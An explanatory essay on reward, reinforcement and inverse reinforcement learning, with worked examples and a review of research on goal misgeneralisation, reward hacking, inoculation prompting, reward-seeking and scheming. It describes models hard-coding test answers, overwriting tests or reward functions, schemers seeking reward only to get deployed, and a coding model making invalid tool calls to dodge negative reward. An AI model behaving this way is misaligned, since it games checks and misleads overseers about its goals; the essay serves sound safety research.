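# Behaviour, reinforcement and implicit reward: when inverse reinforcement learning can recover what a system is pursuing

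## What are behaviour, reward and reinforcement?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring, from a system's behaviour, a reward function that would account for it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Engineers took up the inverse problem largely because good rewards are hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even fitting a peg into a hole, working from camera images, requires a non-trivial reward function. Rewards for walking and driving are even harder to write. People do both easily but would struggle to specify what they are doing well. A car maker can instead record its customers driving and infer a reward from the recordings.

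Researchers can apply the same methods to a machine whose goals are uncertain, but then it matters what "reward" means. People say that a system "gets" reward, "wants" reward or "has" a reward, and these phrases can refer to numbers in a training log, structures inside the machine, or things that exist only in an observer's account of it.

### Environment and policy

A robot is in a building with two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay in its current room or switch to the other, and both actions always work. This is a complete environment, which consists of a set of states (the rooms), a set of actions (stay and switch), and a transition rule τ(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here τ(B | A, switch) = 1. If the robot's wheels sometimes slipped, this probability might be 0.9, with a 0.1 probability of staying in A.

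An environment together with a reward forms a Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For a chess program, the state is the position, along with details such as whether the king has already moved. For a language model, it is the text so far.

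A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The two-room robot's policy is defined by its probabilities of switching in A and in B. The policy "switch in A, stay in B" sets the first to 1 and the second to 0.

A policy is not the same thing as the behaviour seen so far. An observer sees a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The probability of a given trajectory is the probability of the starting state, times the policy's probability for each action taken, times the environment's probability for each move that followed. States that the system never entered contribute nothing to this product. If the robot starts in B and stays there for a thousand steps, the record fits both "switch in A, stay in B" and "stay in both rooms" equally well. Another thousand steps would not help, because someone has to put the robot in A to tell the two policies apart.

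A policy therefore covers many more situations than any log of its behaviour. A language model's policy gives probabilities for replies to every prompt that fits in its input, most of which nobody will ever type. This gap is a direct problem for IRL because, as Gleave and Toyer note, two candidate rewards can both fit a set of demonstrations and still imply different actions in states that the demonstrations never reached.

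### Reward, return and value

A reward function assigns a number to each transition, R(s, a, s′), or in simpler versions to each state or state-action pair. Let the robot's reward be 1 for every step that begins in B and 0 for every step that begins in A, whichever action it takes. A step that leaves B therefore earns 1, while a step from A into B earns 0 and the robot receives its first 1 on the next step.

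Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ = 0.5, the value used for the robot throughout, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. Discounting also keeps the total finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.5.

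Two further quantities measure how good a situation is in the long run. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from starting in s and following the policy from then on. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from starting in s, taking action a first, and following the policy only afterwards. Each can be written in terms of the other, as in the definitions that Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, set out:

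Q(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)

V(s) = the average of Q(s, a) over actions, weighted by π(a | s)

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. An environment may have several optimal policies, but they all share the same V and the same Q, as Skalse and colleagues observe. From here on, V and Q refer to these optimal values unless stated otherwise.

To find the robot's best policy, we can guess that it is to go to B and stay there, work out the values, and then check the guess.

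- V(B) = 1 + 0.5 × V(B), because staying in B earns 1 and leads back to B. Hence V(B) = 2.
- V(A) = 0 + 0.5 × V(B) = 1.
- Q(A, stay) = 0 + 0.5 × V(A) = 0.5.
- Q(A, switch) = 0 + 0.5 × V(B) = 1.
- Q(B, stay) = 1 + 0.5 × V(B) = 2.
- Q(B, switch) = 1 + 0.5 × V(A) = 1.5.

Switching is better in A (1 against 0.5) and staying is better in B (2 against 1.5), so the guess was right. The robot goes to B and stays there. Adding up the rewards directly from A gives the same value, 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1.

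Neither action in room A earns any immediate reward, so the difference of 0.5 between them comes entirely from later rewards. To explain why the robot leaves A, an observer must know where the door leads and how heavily future rewards count. If γ were 0, future rewards would not count at all and the two actions would tie.

An optimal policy always takes the better action, however small its advantage. Many IRL methods instead use a soft-optimal policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, and so would sometimes stay in A.

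### Reinforcement is a change in the policy

Reinforcement is the change in a system's future behaviour that reward numbers cause through a learning rule. Computing V and Q for the robot involved no learning, and we can compute them even for a machine that will never change. The term "reinforcement" comes from psychology, where it traditionally means the strengthening of a pattern of behaviour. Reinforcement learning also uses it for weakening.

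A very small learner is enough to show the mechanism. It has one state and two actions, and it stores a number for each action, called a logit. The probability of an action is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of both exponentials. With both logits at 0, each action has probability 0.5. Suppose the learner takes action 1 and the reward is 1. A standard rule, the policy gradient, then changes each logit by

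learning rate × reward × (1 if this is the action taken, otherwise 0, minus the action's current probability).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the logit of action 1 changes by 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05, and the logit of action 2 changes by 0.1 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.05. This raises the probability of action 1 from 0.5 to 1/(1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 0.525. That increase is the reinforcement, and the reward is the 1 that multiplies the learning rate in both updates.

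Practical algorithms nearly always subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward before multiplying. If we repeat the step with a baseline of 1, the multiplier is 1 − 1 = 0, so neither logit moves and the probability of action 1 stays at 0.5. The learner took the same action and received the same reward, but this time the reward reinforced nothing. With the same baseline, a reward of 0 gives a multiplier of −1, and the probability of action 1 falls to about 0.475.

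The baseline removes noise from the learning updates. Suppose both actions always pay 1, so there is nothing to learn. Without a baseline, the rule still makes whichever action the learner took more likely. These changes cancel on average, but each one depends on which action happened to be sampled. Subtracting a baseline of 1 makes every update zero, which removes the noise without changing the average.

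Other learning rules calculate the multiplier differently. Temporal-difference methods, which learn estimates of V as they go, use the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current state. Once the robot's estimates have settled at V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2, each step it spends in B brings a reward of 1 and a multiplier of 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = 0. The robot could therefore stay in B for ever, receiving reward at every step but no reinforcement.

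Conversely, a step with no reward can be reinforced. Suppose that, early in learning, the estimate for B is already 2 while the estimate for A is still 0. The step from A to B gives no reward, but the multiplier is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0 = 1, so an algorithm that uses it to adjust the policy will make switching in A more likely.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If a model produces eight answers and six are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.75. Each correct answer then gets a multiplier of +0.25 and each wrong one −0.75. If all eight are correct, every answer earns the full reward but gets a multiplier of 0. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*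 (2026) states that a prompt whose sampled answers all receive the same reward contributes zero gradient, whether the answers are all right or all wrong. Some versions of GRPO also divide each multiplier by the spread of rewards in the group, which would mean dividing zero by zero when the rewards are all the same. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual convention of setting the result to 0. The model's behaviour on that prompt may still change, since updates from other prompts alter the same parameters, but the rewards for those eight answers don't contribute to the change.

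This can happen often. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the chance that eight independent answers are all correct or all wrong is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is under 1% at p = 0.5 but about 66% at p = 0.05. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) studies models that spent too long on supervised training before reinforcement learning. It reports that at the worst point 85% of groups produced no gradient. The policy had effectively stopped changing, even though every answer still received a score.

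### Three things called "the system's reward"

The word "reward" is confusing partly because theorists use it for two roles. In slides on what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the requirement that reward provide update signals from the requirement that it be what the agent tries to achieve. One quantity may not meet both requirements. For a machine under observation, "reward" could also mean the reward that an observer would ascribe to it.

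The *training signal* is the stream of reward numbers that changed the system during learning. It is narrower than a reward function, which assigns a number to every transition, including those that never occurred. If the robot never switched out of B during training, the 1 that the reward function assigns to that move had no effect on the system. The forum post *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* explains that a typical training process collects episodes of behaviour, scores them with the reward function, and then adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The adjusting procedure receives the score, but the model does not, unless a designer feeds it back in as an input, which common methods do not do. The post compares training to a breeder keeping the dogs that happen to sit, rather than an owner handing out biscuits. The analogy is loose, because gradient updates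 adjust a single policy and discard no individuals. People disagree about whether systems trained this way come to seek reward anyway, and *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that they will not come to value it primarily.

The *internal objective* is a goal represented inside the system and used there to choose actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call it the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective, the criterion the training process uses to select among possible systems. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Having an internal objective therefore depends on a system's internal structure, and a system may have none. For example, one robot in the two rooms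 might store a map and the rule "B is worth 1, A is worth 0", and compute action values before every move. Another might contain only two lines of code: if in A, switch; if in B, stay. Only the first has an internal objective, but their policies are identical, so their behaviour in these two rooms cannot be used to tell them apart.

The *implicit reward* is a reward function that the system's behaviour can be explained as pursuing. Both robots have one, since "1 in B, 0 in A" explains the behaviour of either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early version of the idea, the reward function an agent "seems" to be optimising, which perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. Hubinger and colleagues use the same definition under the name "behavioral objective" and acknowledge that a system needs very little to have one. Even a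 bottle cap has one, because its behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. An implicit reward is informative only when it is simpler than a list of the behaviour it explains, or when it predicts behaviour not yet observed.

That definition depends heavily on the phrase "perfect inverse reinforcement learning", which is closer to a placeholder than a procedure. It doesn't specify whether the system makes mistakes, which actions count as available to it, or how to choose between two rewards that fit the behaviour equally well. Any method that runs on a computer has to settle these questions, and the reward function it outputs, the *inferred reward*, depends on how it settles them.

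## How can a system's behaviour differ from what its training rewarded?

A training signal and the resulting policy can each vary while the other stays fixed. The two-room robot shows that different signals can produce the same policy. So far it has received a reward of 1 for each step that begins in B. Suppose the designer instead gives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in B. V(B) is still 2, but V(A) rises from 1 to 2 because the step from A to B is now rewarded. In A, switching is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In B, staying is worth 2 and switching is worth 1. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there. Starting from A, the robot would receive rewards of 0, 1, 1, 1, … under the old signal and 1, 1, 1, 1, … under the new one, but an observer who saw only its movements could not tell which sequence it had received.

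The opposite case, in which one signal can lead to several policies, causes more trouble in practice. If two reward functions agree on every situation that occurs in training, they produce the same signal, and no learning rule can respond to their difference. The system's later behaviour in a situation where the two disagree depends on other things, such as the network's architecture and what it had already learned.

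### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, so going for the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system stops being competent in an unfamiliar situation.

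Raw success rates can hide the effect, because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a rerun with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps, in which the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The extra 3.63 percentage points may come simply from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, and the agent ran straight past the coins it missed.

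A little variety in training largely removes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These experiments changed the training levels but not the reward function.

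The original agent's goal is harder to identify. "Move right" and "go to the wall" both fit its behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. But training had also produced a critic, a part of the network that estimates the value of each situation and helps to calculate the learning updates. The critic assigned its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Across 950 images, its estimates showed no discernible difference depending on whether a coin was present, even though the designers had rewarded the coin. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

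Sometimes the training data don't determine which generalisation is correct. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure if the designers wanted lines, but nothing in training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a policy's movements to decide whether it has misgeneralised its goal or merely broken down. In one, the policy is an agent pursuing some reward function from a list. In the other, it is a "device", an arbitrary rule that pursues nothing. In a small grid world, the movements of a policy that kept going to the old goal position were about e¹⁶ times more probable under the agent explanation. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck elsewhere, the device explanation fit slightly better. The same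 calculation gives a probability for each reward function on the list, so it is a small instance of inverse reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to say which reward functions belong on the list.

### The same answers under different prompts

For a language model, the situation includes the prompt, so researchers can train on identical answers and vary only the text before them.

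In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths questions with answers rewritten in capitalised Spanish. The model then answered unrelated questions in capitalised Spanish too. They repeated the training with a line added before each example, telling the model that it always speaks Spanish. When tested without that line, the model replied in English, but still often used capitals. When the added line was about capitals instead, the model replied in ordinary lower-case Spanish.

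A separate paper by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also called *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the idea to reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. They trained Qwen 2 7B on programs that hard-code the answer to the one visible test, and in some runs they added an instruction asking for this. Those models hacked less than the others once the instruction was removed. With two of the four instructions, they also solved more problems than before any training, even though every training example was a hack. Irrelevant instructions, such as one about avoiding C#, worked much worse, so a mismatch between training and test prompts does not alone explain the result.

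Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, which amounts to the policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 for every answer in the dataset and no baseline. In the simple learner described earlier, the push towards an answer is then proportional to 1 minus its current probability. If the prompt raises the probability of a Spanish answer from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. Tan and colleagues propose a similar explanation, that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so leaves less pressure to change the model in general. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes the work of Wichers and colleagues similarly.

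That explanation can't be complete. None of the instructions made the original Qwen 2 model hack, so they had not raised the probability of hacking in advance, yet they still worked on it. The technique is also sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" at the start of an instruction made it much less effective. The unwanted behaviour may also persist but appear only under some prompts. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, which tends to make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Inoculation mostly prevented this, but a system prompt telling the model that it writes insecure code could make it malicious again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise finds inoculated GPT-4.1 models that misbehave under some system prompts.

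In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, the experimenters gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, along with a system prompt urging it to pass the tests regardless. It hacked 28% of the time. They discarded every hack and fine-tuned the model on the 146 honest answers that remained, without the system prompt. The model then hacked more often on new problems of the same kind. When they trained on the same honest answers with the system prompt included, it hacked less often.

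The reasoning that came before the answers is the likely cause. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included the observation that one was wrong. Alex Turner, who suggested the experiment, concludes that training reinforces the computations behind an answer as well as the answer itself. A commenter on the post agrees that training makes the written reasoning more likely, since it is part of the text, but argues that training strengthens whichever computations can most easily produce that text, which need not be the ones that originally produced it. Training on the answers alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

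The post also reports that a model trained only on honest answers, with the prompt deleted, hacked nearly as often as one trained in the standard way only on hacks. A commenter pointed out that the standard run kept the system prompt encouraging hacking, and so may have taught the model to hack when asked, which makes the comparison less striking. The effect also depends on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already hacked a great deal, hacked less after training on the honest answers with the prompt deleted, but still more than after standard training on them. The experimenters do not think this mechanism explains reward hacking in today's leading models.

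In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers it learns from, so its initial habits have more influence. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a setup in which honesty and cheating earn the same reward. Qwen3-4B writes programs under various system prompts. It earns 3 points if its program passes the real tests or if its own test function runs without an error, plus 0.5 if the code compiles. GRPO compares sixteen answers to each problem. If ten solve it honestly, six cheat and all compile, every answer scores 3.5, so the rewards in that group don't favour honesty over cheating.

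When some answers fail, initial habits can decide the outcome. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time, cheats 5% of the time and fails otherwise, with a reward of 1 for solving or cheating and 0 for failing. The average reward is 0.25. With one logit per option, the average policy-gradient step changes each logit in proportion to

the option's probability × (its reward − the average reward).

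That gives 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 for solving and 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375 for cheating. Solving's lead over cheating grows, even though both earn the same reward. If a different system prompt had reversed the two starting rates, cheating would have had the growing lead instead.

Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares it with penalties for detected hacks in two environments, one where Qwen3-4B can overwrite its tests and another that partly rewards flattery. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only modest protection, which varied between runs. Both studies used small research environments, so their results may not be a good guide to a full training run at a leading laboratory.

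### Does a system come to pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) had already set out the general view behind the perfect-labels experiment. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was doing at the time. That probably included recognising rubbish and moving towards it but not thinking about the button, so the presses do not strengthen any tendency to seek the button. Turner concludes that reward should be understood as reshaping the network rather than giving it a goal.

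Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward does not necessarily produce systems that seek it, because training selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for seeking red things. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it did not produce people whose main aim is to spread their genes. Theorems guarantee that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action, which would soon destroy a real robot.

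Ringer, in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, frames the argument as one about selection and applies it to CoinRun. The reward only selected parameters that led to the coin, and parameters for "always move right" did so as well as parameters for "move towards the coin". The agent's later behaviour looks like a sudden change of goal if we imagine that it wanted coins during training. Ringer does allow that training could select a system with an internal goal closely tied to human approval, and that such a system might deceive people to achieve it. On this view, goal-directedness is a possible result of training, and anyone making an argument about deception has to explain how training would produce it.

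Several replies to Turner's essay dispute how far its argument applies. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour systems that choose actions this way. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out what will get the highest rating. Steve Byrnes replied that a slightly higher reward might not determine which policy training produces. Regularisation, which penalises some kinds of network during training, might favour a policy that earns a little less. An agent that already cared about the task might also avoid trying actions that would lead training to change what it cares about. Which side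 is right depends largely on how often, during training, the action that earns the most reward differs from the one that best completes the task, and on how thoroughly the system explores. Both vary between training runs.

Other critics point to systems that plan. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, searches through future positions and works backwards from wins and losses. Such programs will give up pieces or territory whenever this raises their estimated chance of winning, so they seem to pursue the reward itself and not something that accompanied it in training. Turner responds that AlphaZero gets most of its strength from a learned evaluation of positions, not from searching directly on the reward. Turner also added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the environment to plan. Even within this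 limit there are exceptions, because a network that receives its past rewards as inputs can learn to pursue whatever is currently rewarded. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that a trained system pursues reward, but it does not rule this out.

### Gaming a task and optimising the signal

Language models have since become notorious for reward hacking, and people began asking Turner whether this refuted the essay. Turner answered that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs of a test. In reward optimisation, it tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. The essay was about reward optimisation, but almost all the reward hacking people have observed is specification gaming.

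Turner's main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which researchers tried to lead Claude by stages towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That is good evidence against a strong general urge to tamper, but a system could value reward and pursue it without tampering, by doing whatever it expected to score well. Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable test for whether a system values reward, because different motives can produce the same behaviour. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be repeating something it has read, using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

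Turner has withdrawn one of the essay's arguments, which assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had acquired other goals, much as people come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward circuitry. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so the training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. They have also read that clever AIs seek reward, and might come to behave that way themselves. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

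Turner has turned this into two testable predictions. The first fails if someone publishes a system that meets three conditions:

- it chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks;
- it got that way through standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations to that effect;
- it tries to influence the signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

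The second prediction, which is about the cause, fails only if there is also good evidence that the behaviour does not come from stereotypes about AI, such as a replication in a model trained on no text about AI.

### Which motivations would training favour?

If several motivations would earn the same reward, reward alone cannot determine which one a system ends up with. The behavioural selection model addresses this by treating a trained system as a collection of patterns of computation, each with some influence over what the system does. A pattern leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward increases or decreases the pattern's influence, including its influence after deployment. The model predicts which patterns will last from how much each one causes its own reinforcement.

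Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three kinds of motivation that do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker aims at reward itself, or at some other close cause of its own continued influence. A schemer has a different, long-term goal and seeks reward only because it needs to be deployed to achieve that goal. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests and sounding helpful, which together produce high-scoring behaviour. All three earn the maximum in the idealised version of the model.

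An agent with the motivation its developers intended may earn less reward than the others. Suppose a coding agent gets a point for every test it passes and one of the tests is wrong. An agent that cares only about correct code will lose that point, while the other three will get it.

Which of the three develops depends on what makes some patterns easier to acquire than others. Fitness-seekers and schemers each need only one goal for all situations, which favours them if training is biased towards simplicity. Schemers are also favoured because many possible long-term goals would make a system scheme. But a schemer has to work out that reward serves its goal, and because training never requires this extra reasoning, it might disappear and leave a fitness-seeker. A bias towards quick, specialised habits would favour the kludge. The model does not include weights for these considerations, and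 it does not predict that the motivation with the highest reward will always win. Many current systems probably finish training without ever having tried some hacks that would have been highly rewarded, so their behaviour stays closer to what they learned before reinforcement learning began.

Fitness-seekers can also differ in what they seek. One might seek reward on the whole episode, and another might seek the return that follows each action. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode, without discounting, the two quantities are equal at every step and the systems behave identically. Their behaviour can differ when rewards also arrive earlier. A third type, the influence-seeker, aims to be the system that gets deployed, even if that means getting less reward.

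Redwood Research proposes "honest tests" to tell some of these apart. The developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside a sealed environment. A system that cares only about reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum, even though it knows the developers will then not deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline the offer. But developers who train away every model that fails may be left with influence-seekers and schemers, which pass the test.

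### Evidence of reward-seeking

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measure how far models seek reward by giving them contrasting beliefs. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the judgements of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the behaviour its designers intended. Apollo Research, which carried out the work with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking during training. The resulting models may go against their developers' intentions when they believe that this will earn more reward.

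This supports Christiano's position more than Turner's, but it does not settle Turner's first prediction. Under the study's definition, a model can count as a reward-seeker by guessing what the grader will score highly and producing it, without interfering with the grader, but Turner's third condition requires interference. The second prediction is further from being tested, because a test would require a model free of the usual ideas about AI.

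Honest tests may also be difficult to carry out. OpenAI found that by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, a model sometimes reasoned about evaluation and reward so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. Such a model may not believe an honest offer. It may also be wrong about what earns reward. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but conclude that following them is rewarded. It would then be seeking reward while doing the opposite of what the test was designed to reward.

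## Does a system that has stopped learning still have a reward?

Developers usually fix a model's weights before they release it. People may then use the model for months, and nothing they type alters the network. One might conclude that such a system no longer has a reward, apart from whatever an observer can work out from its behaviour. The argument goes as follows:

1. Reinforcement is a change in behaviour caused by a signal.
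2. In a stationary system, nothing changes the policy.
3. So no present signal is reinforcing the system.
4. So its reward must be inferred from its behaviour.

If this is right, inverse reinforcement learning is the only way to find a fixed system's reward. The method's usual assumption suits such a system. Skalse and Abate (2023) explain in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* that the method typically assumes a stationary policy that some reward function produced.

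But step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if no signal is acting on a system now, other evidence may survive, such as training logs or the contents of the network. The meaning of "reward" also changes between the steps, from a training signal in step 3 to the implicit reward that an observer infers to explain behaviour.

Premise 1 is too broad. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less. This signal changes what the person will do, but only by informing them. Reinforcement, as defined earlier, also requires a reward and a learning rule.

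Premise 2 is true by definition, but whether a system counts as stationary depends on how we describe it. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy as a rule that can take account of the whole history of states, actions and rewards, and calls it stationary if the action depends only on the current state. Every learner is then non-stationary, because it comes to act differently in the same state. But if we count the history as part of the state, a learner and its learning rule together are one fixed rule.

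Whether a system has stopped learning also depends on how long we watch it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version is fixed, so someone studying it for an afternoon could treat it as stationary, but over a week Composer is still learning, and its behaviour changes in response to the reward. The developers at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward, until the developers began counting those calls as failures.

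### A learner that has settled

A system's behaviour can stop changing because its learning is off or because it has nothing left to learn. The two-room robot, for example, stops changing once its temporal-difference estimates have settled at V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 2, although it still receives a reward of 1 at every step in B. If the designer stops rewarding steps in B, the next multiplier is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, and the robot starts to learn that B is worth less. A copy with its learning switched off would behave identically until the reward changed, but it would stay in B for ever.

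In a less predictable environment, a settled learner's updates are zero only on average. If the robot's wheels slip on one switch in ten and leave it in A, V(A) settles at about 0.947. A successful switch then has a multiplier of 0.5 × 2 − 0.947 = +0.053, and a slip has a multiplier of 0.5 × 0.947 − 0.947 = −0.474. Successful switches are nine times as common, so the two cancel out on average, and the estimate keeps fluctuating slightly around 0.947.

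Step 3 is therefore misleading for a settled learner. The signal causes no net change, but the policy still depends on the signal staying as it is. An observer can discover this only by finding out what would happen if the signal were different.

### Rewards in the prompt

A language model with fixed weights can also respond to rewards in its prompt. Its state is the text so far, so marking an earlier attempt "Reward: 3" instead of "Reward: 0" puts the model in a different state, and a fixed policy can respond differently to the two. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning.

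Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had GPT-4.1 make repeated attempts at the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The same model, given a different prompt, rated each step of an attempt from 0 to 3 by how likely it was to lead to 24. The next prompt contained all the previous attempts and their ratings, along with an instruction that alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts so far. Within 50 rounds the model had solved 90% of the problems, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and the experimenters picked out any correct one.

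How can a network learn without changing its weights? The estimates that a learner would normally store in its weights can instead sit in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while reading the prompt. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a transformer trained to estimate values can come to carry out temporal-difference learning in this way. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out the rule. The prompt lists some transitions and their rewards, and with suitable weights each layer of the network adds to its current estimate the sum, over those transitions, of

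(reward + γ × estimated value of the next state − estimated value of the current state) × features of the current state.

The part in brackets is the temporal-difference multiplier. For the robot, the features only need to show which room it is in, so each transition updates the estimate for the room where that transition began. Suppose the prompt lists a step from A to B with reward 0 and a step from B to B with reward 1. Starting from zero, the estimates of V(A) and V(B) are 0 and 1 after one layer, 0.5 and 1.5 after two, and 0.75 and 1.75 after three, approaching 1 and 2. If both listed rewards were 0, the same weights would leave both estimates at 0.

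Models trained on ordinary text may do something similar. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) finds features in a model's activations that track the temporal-difference errors of a reinforcement learner on the same tasks. Song and colleagues examined 2,048 of Qwen3-32B's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. In 29.1% of them, attention to an answer correlated significantly with its reward, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

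None of this shows that the rewards cause most of the improvement. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave models their earlier attempts with true rewards, random rewards, no rewards, or flipped rewards that made the worst attempts look best. Qwen-3.5-9B improved almost as much in every case. In a further test, they gave six models a fixed set of earlier programs for each task. Models improved in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and task, but the true rewards worked better than both the flipped and the random ones in only 14.

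The rewards did have a small effect, but it was much weaker than the effect of seeing the earlier programs. With no earlier attempts in its prompt, Qwen wrote the lowest-scoring program 0.7% of the time. Showing it the earlier programs without their scores raised this to 3.1%, and adding the true scores lowered it only to 2.5%. Moving the highest-scoring program to the end of the list, with its score unchanged, raised the rate at which Qwen repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

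Song and colleagues found that performance fell without rewards, but in one comparison they set every reward to 0, which also marks all the model's attempts as failures. Flipping or randomising the rewards is a better test of whether the model learns from their values. But Kwon and colleagues did not test very large models, which may use rewards more.

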